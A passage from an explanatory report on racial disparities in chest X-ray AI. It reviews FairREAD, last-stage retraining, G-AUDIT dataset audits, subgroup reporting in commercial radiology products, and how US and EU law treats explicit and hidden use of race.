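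The team trained models for four findings on CheXpert. Compared with ordinary training, FairREAD raised the average AUROC from 0.819 to 0.839 and narrowed the average gap in error rates from 16.8 to 12.9 percentage points. The ordinary models also had separate thresholds, so the thresholds alone don't explain the improvement. For two findings, the team also tested the models on MIMIC-CXR:

| Gap in error rates (percentage points) | Stanford, ordinary | Stanford, FairREAD | Boston, ordinary | Boston, FairREAD |
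|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 17.6 | 11.3 | 47.1 | 37.8 |
| Pleural effusion | 7.9 | 7.7 | 30.4 | 16.6 |

FairREAD also had the smaller gap in Boston, but its gaps there were two to three times as large as at Stanford. For effusions, its AUROC was slightly higher in Boston (0.91) than at Stanford (0.90). Since the model still ranked patients well, a likely cause of the larger gaps is that its thresholds didn't fit the new hospital. Small groups in the Boston test set may also have inflated the gaps.

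The rule for choosing thresholds mattered about as much as the model. The team also tested the same FairREAD model with a common alternative rule, which maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly classified as negative). The average gap was then 17.6 points, slightly worse than the ordinary model's gap under the team's own rule. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave a gap of 37.7 points, but 0.5 was so high that the model labeled almost every image negative, so this result doesn't show how shared thresholds perform in general.

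These results are weak evidence about race specifically, because each gap is the largest difference between any two of eight groups defined by race (White or non-White), sex, and age (under or over 60). Most of the benefit might come from giving the model patients' ages. "Non-White" also combines Black and Asian patients, whose error rates differ in other studies. Gao and colleagues simplified race this way because some groups were tiny, with only 31 Native American samples in their data. They also deliberately removed training images to make disease rates differ more between groups, so the improvement could be smaller on ordinary hospital data.

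A race-aware model is open to the same criticism as the race corrections for kidney and lung tests, but as with those corrections, a hospital can check how much the recorded race affects the score by changing it and running the same X-ray again. This check would capture all of race's influence only if the encoder had hidden race. The evidence that it had is a two-dimensional plot without racial clusters, and such plots can easily miss race information that a probe would find.

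### Retraining only the last stage

A hospital may not have race data for every patient or the computing power to retrain a whole network. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs neither. They froze a DenseNet-121 and replaced its prediction layer with XGBoost, a classifier that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. This left about 20,000 parameters to train instead of about 8 million.

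The team combined this with active learning, in which developers repeatedly add the images the model is least certain about. They began with 15,000 labeled images and added 2,000 in each of ten rounds. They used race only to choose the training settings, never as an input to the classifier. The score for choosing those settings rose with overall performance and fell with the gaps between groups by sex, age and race. The hospital therefore needs race data to develop the model, but not to use it on each new patient.

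According to Mottez and colleagues, the combination reduced the gaps for all three attributes more than any other method they tried, both on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR. As an example, they give the share of effusions the model missed in women:

| | White | Asian | Black | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 2.3 points |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 1.0 point |

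The model missed fewer effusions in White and Black women and slightly more in Asian women. The gap between Black and White women started at only half a percentage point and did not shrink. The miss rates are also about three times what one would expect from the team's thresholds, which were meant to find more than 95% of effusions.

A bigger concern is that the team measured fairness by comparing groups on the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on prevalence. This area summarizes what share of a model's positive calls are correct as it finds more of the disease. A model that guesses at random gets an area equal to the share of patients who are sick. In the team's data, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients had an enlarged heart, so random guessing would produce a gap of 6.8 points for that finding. The original model's racial gap averaged 8.7 points over four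 findings. Some of that gap may have come from differences in prevalence, and shrinking it need not make the model's errors fairer.

Mottez and colleagues also thought poor labels were unlikely to explain the gaps, because eight radiologists disagreed at similar rates over White patients (9.6%) and Asian patients (8.7%). The comparison included no Black patients, and radiologists also agree when they all miss the same disease.

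Retraining the last stage can't recover signs of disease that the frozen network has discarded, and the team acknowledges that it may not fully correct misleading correlations. But it takes little enough computation that a hospital can repeat it on data from its own patients.

### Audits before and after installation

None of these remedies is safe to use without checking its results. Developers can start with the training data. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For every recorded attribute, G-AUDIT measures utility, which is how strongly the attribute is associated with the diagnosis, and detectability, which is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or other input. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

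In a collection of 25,331 skin images, the year of collection and the original height and width of the image, which can reveal the clinic or the camera, scored highest. Skin color was moderately detectable but had a utility of zero. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, who worked on the tool, describes how a clinic becomes a shortcut. One clinic specializes in cancer and often photographs a ruler beside the tumor, so a model learns to associate rulers with cancer.

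In a set of health-record texts, the doctor's specialty was a more likely shortcut than the patient's race for two of three tasks. But about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could treat racial groups differently.

Drenkow and colleagues did not test G-AUDIT on X-rays. In X-ray datasets, race would have high detectability but probably modest utility, because it is only loosely associated with most findings. The tool can't examine attributes that nobody recorded, and if doctors missed disease in one group, it would calculate utility from wrong diagnoses. It also identifies only the attributes a model could exploit, so developers still have to test the finished model on each group.

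Few published tests report results by demographic group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients and the results for groups defined by sex, age or race, and only eight did so for race. Neither newer studies nor those without manufacturer funding were significantly more likely to report results by group. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* reports that none of the approved products it covers came with results by age, sex or ethnicity.

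A good overall result can hide a very bad one for a small group. Suppose 14 of 100 sick patients are Asian, and a product finds 84 of the 100. All 14 could be among the 16 it misses, making its sensitivity for Asian patients 0%. Walston and colleagues calculate that to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points, a study needs 139 sick patients in each group. If 10% of patients have the disease, the study needs about 1,400 patients per group. For a group that makes up 7% of patients, like Black patients in CheXpert, a hospital would have to test the product on about 20,000 people.

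Each hospital also has to test the model itself, because good results elsewhere may not carry over. In *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023) describe a commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold to customers representing hundreds of hospitals. When one of them, Michigan Medicine, tested the model, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The company overhauled the model after the test was published, not because of planned monitoring. Gichoya and colleagues want audits to begin when developers collect data and continue after a hospital installs the model.

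Monitoring is slow, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between group A's sensitivity of 82% and group B's 74%, a hospital would need more than 400 patients with effusions in each group. At group B's prevalence, that means following more than 2,500 of its patients and establishing which of them actually had effusions. Hospitals could reach those numbers sooner by pooling their results, but pooling risks creating the misleading racial gaps described earlier. An audit doesn't repair anything, but without one, a hospital can't know whether it needs a remedy or whether a remedy has worked.

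### Unseen and open use of race in law

Regulators don't guarantee that such tests have taken place. Walston and colleagues write that FDA approval or the CE mark required by European law shows that a product performs its intended task, but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 recommended that manufacturers report performance by demographic group, but FDA guidance is not binding.

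US hospitals have their own obligations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) applies this prohibition to software and other tools. Hospitals must not discriminate by race through any such tool. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that "employ input variables or factors that measure race" and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

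These duties are still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended protection to gender identity. The provision on decision support tools is not among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register notice (2026).

The regulation treats explicit use of race differently from hidden use. FairREAD takes race as an input, so a hospital that used it would have to identify it and reduce the risk. Separate thresholds for each race would very likely count too, since race is a factor in the decision. An ordinary X-ray model receives only pixels. On the natural reading, these don't "measure" race, although one could argue that they do if a network can recognize race from them, and the regulation doesn't address the question. If they don't, an ordinary model would fall only under the general ban, even if it depended on race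 more heavily than FairREAD does. The same would probably be true of the model that Mottez and colleagues retrained, because race influenced its settings but is not an input.

A second legal change has widened this difference. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Federal regulations long applied it to practices with discriminatory effects, even unintended ones. The Department of Justice (2025) rescinded parts of its regulations to end this, and the US health department, HHS, did the same in July 2026. HHS will still act against intentional discrimination and may use statistical disparities as part of the evidence. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* disputes the government's premise that the statute covers only intentional discrimination.

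The change doesn't amend the Section 1557 regulation, although it may affect how HHS enforces it. Under Title VI, a model that misses more disease in Black patients is now hard to challenge if no one intended the disparity. A hospital that sets a different threshold for Black patients may be easier to challenge, because it is deliberately treating patients differently by race, even if its purpose is to find disease in Black patients as often as in others.

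None of these texts directly addresses whether separate thresholds by race are lawful. The Section 1557 regulation requires hospitals to reduce the risk from tools that measure race but doesn't ban the tools, which implies that some uses are acceptable. A hospital could argue that its thresholds prevent discrimination by equalizing missed diagnoses. But HHS criticizes "race-based decision-making" that aims to reduce statistical disparities. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, it also deleted a provision that had allowed special consideration of race to reach groups a program was not serving adequately. A hospital that adopts racial thresholds now takes a real legal risk. Thresholds for each type of X-ray, better labels and retraining with race data used only in development seem safer, because none of them makes an individual patient's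 result depend on recorded race.

Another obstacle is that European law restricts the processing of data on racial or ethnic origin. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems. They may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This exception could permit an audit by race, or the kind of tuning that Mottez and colleagues did. It is a much weaker basis for separate thresholds, which would require the hospital to keep using each patient's race for as long as the model is in service.
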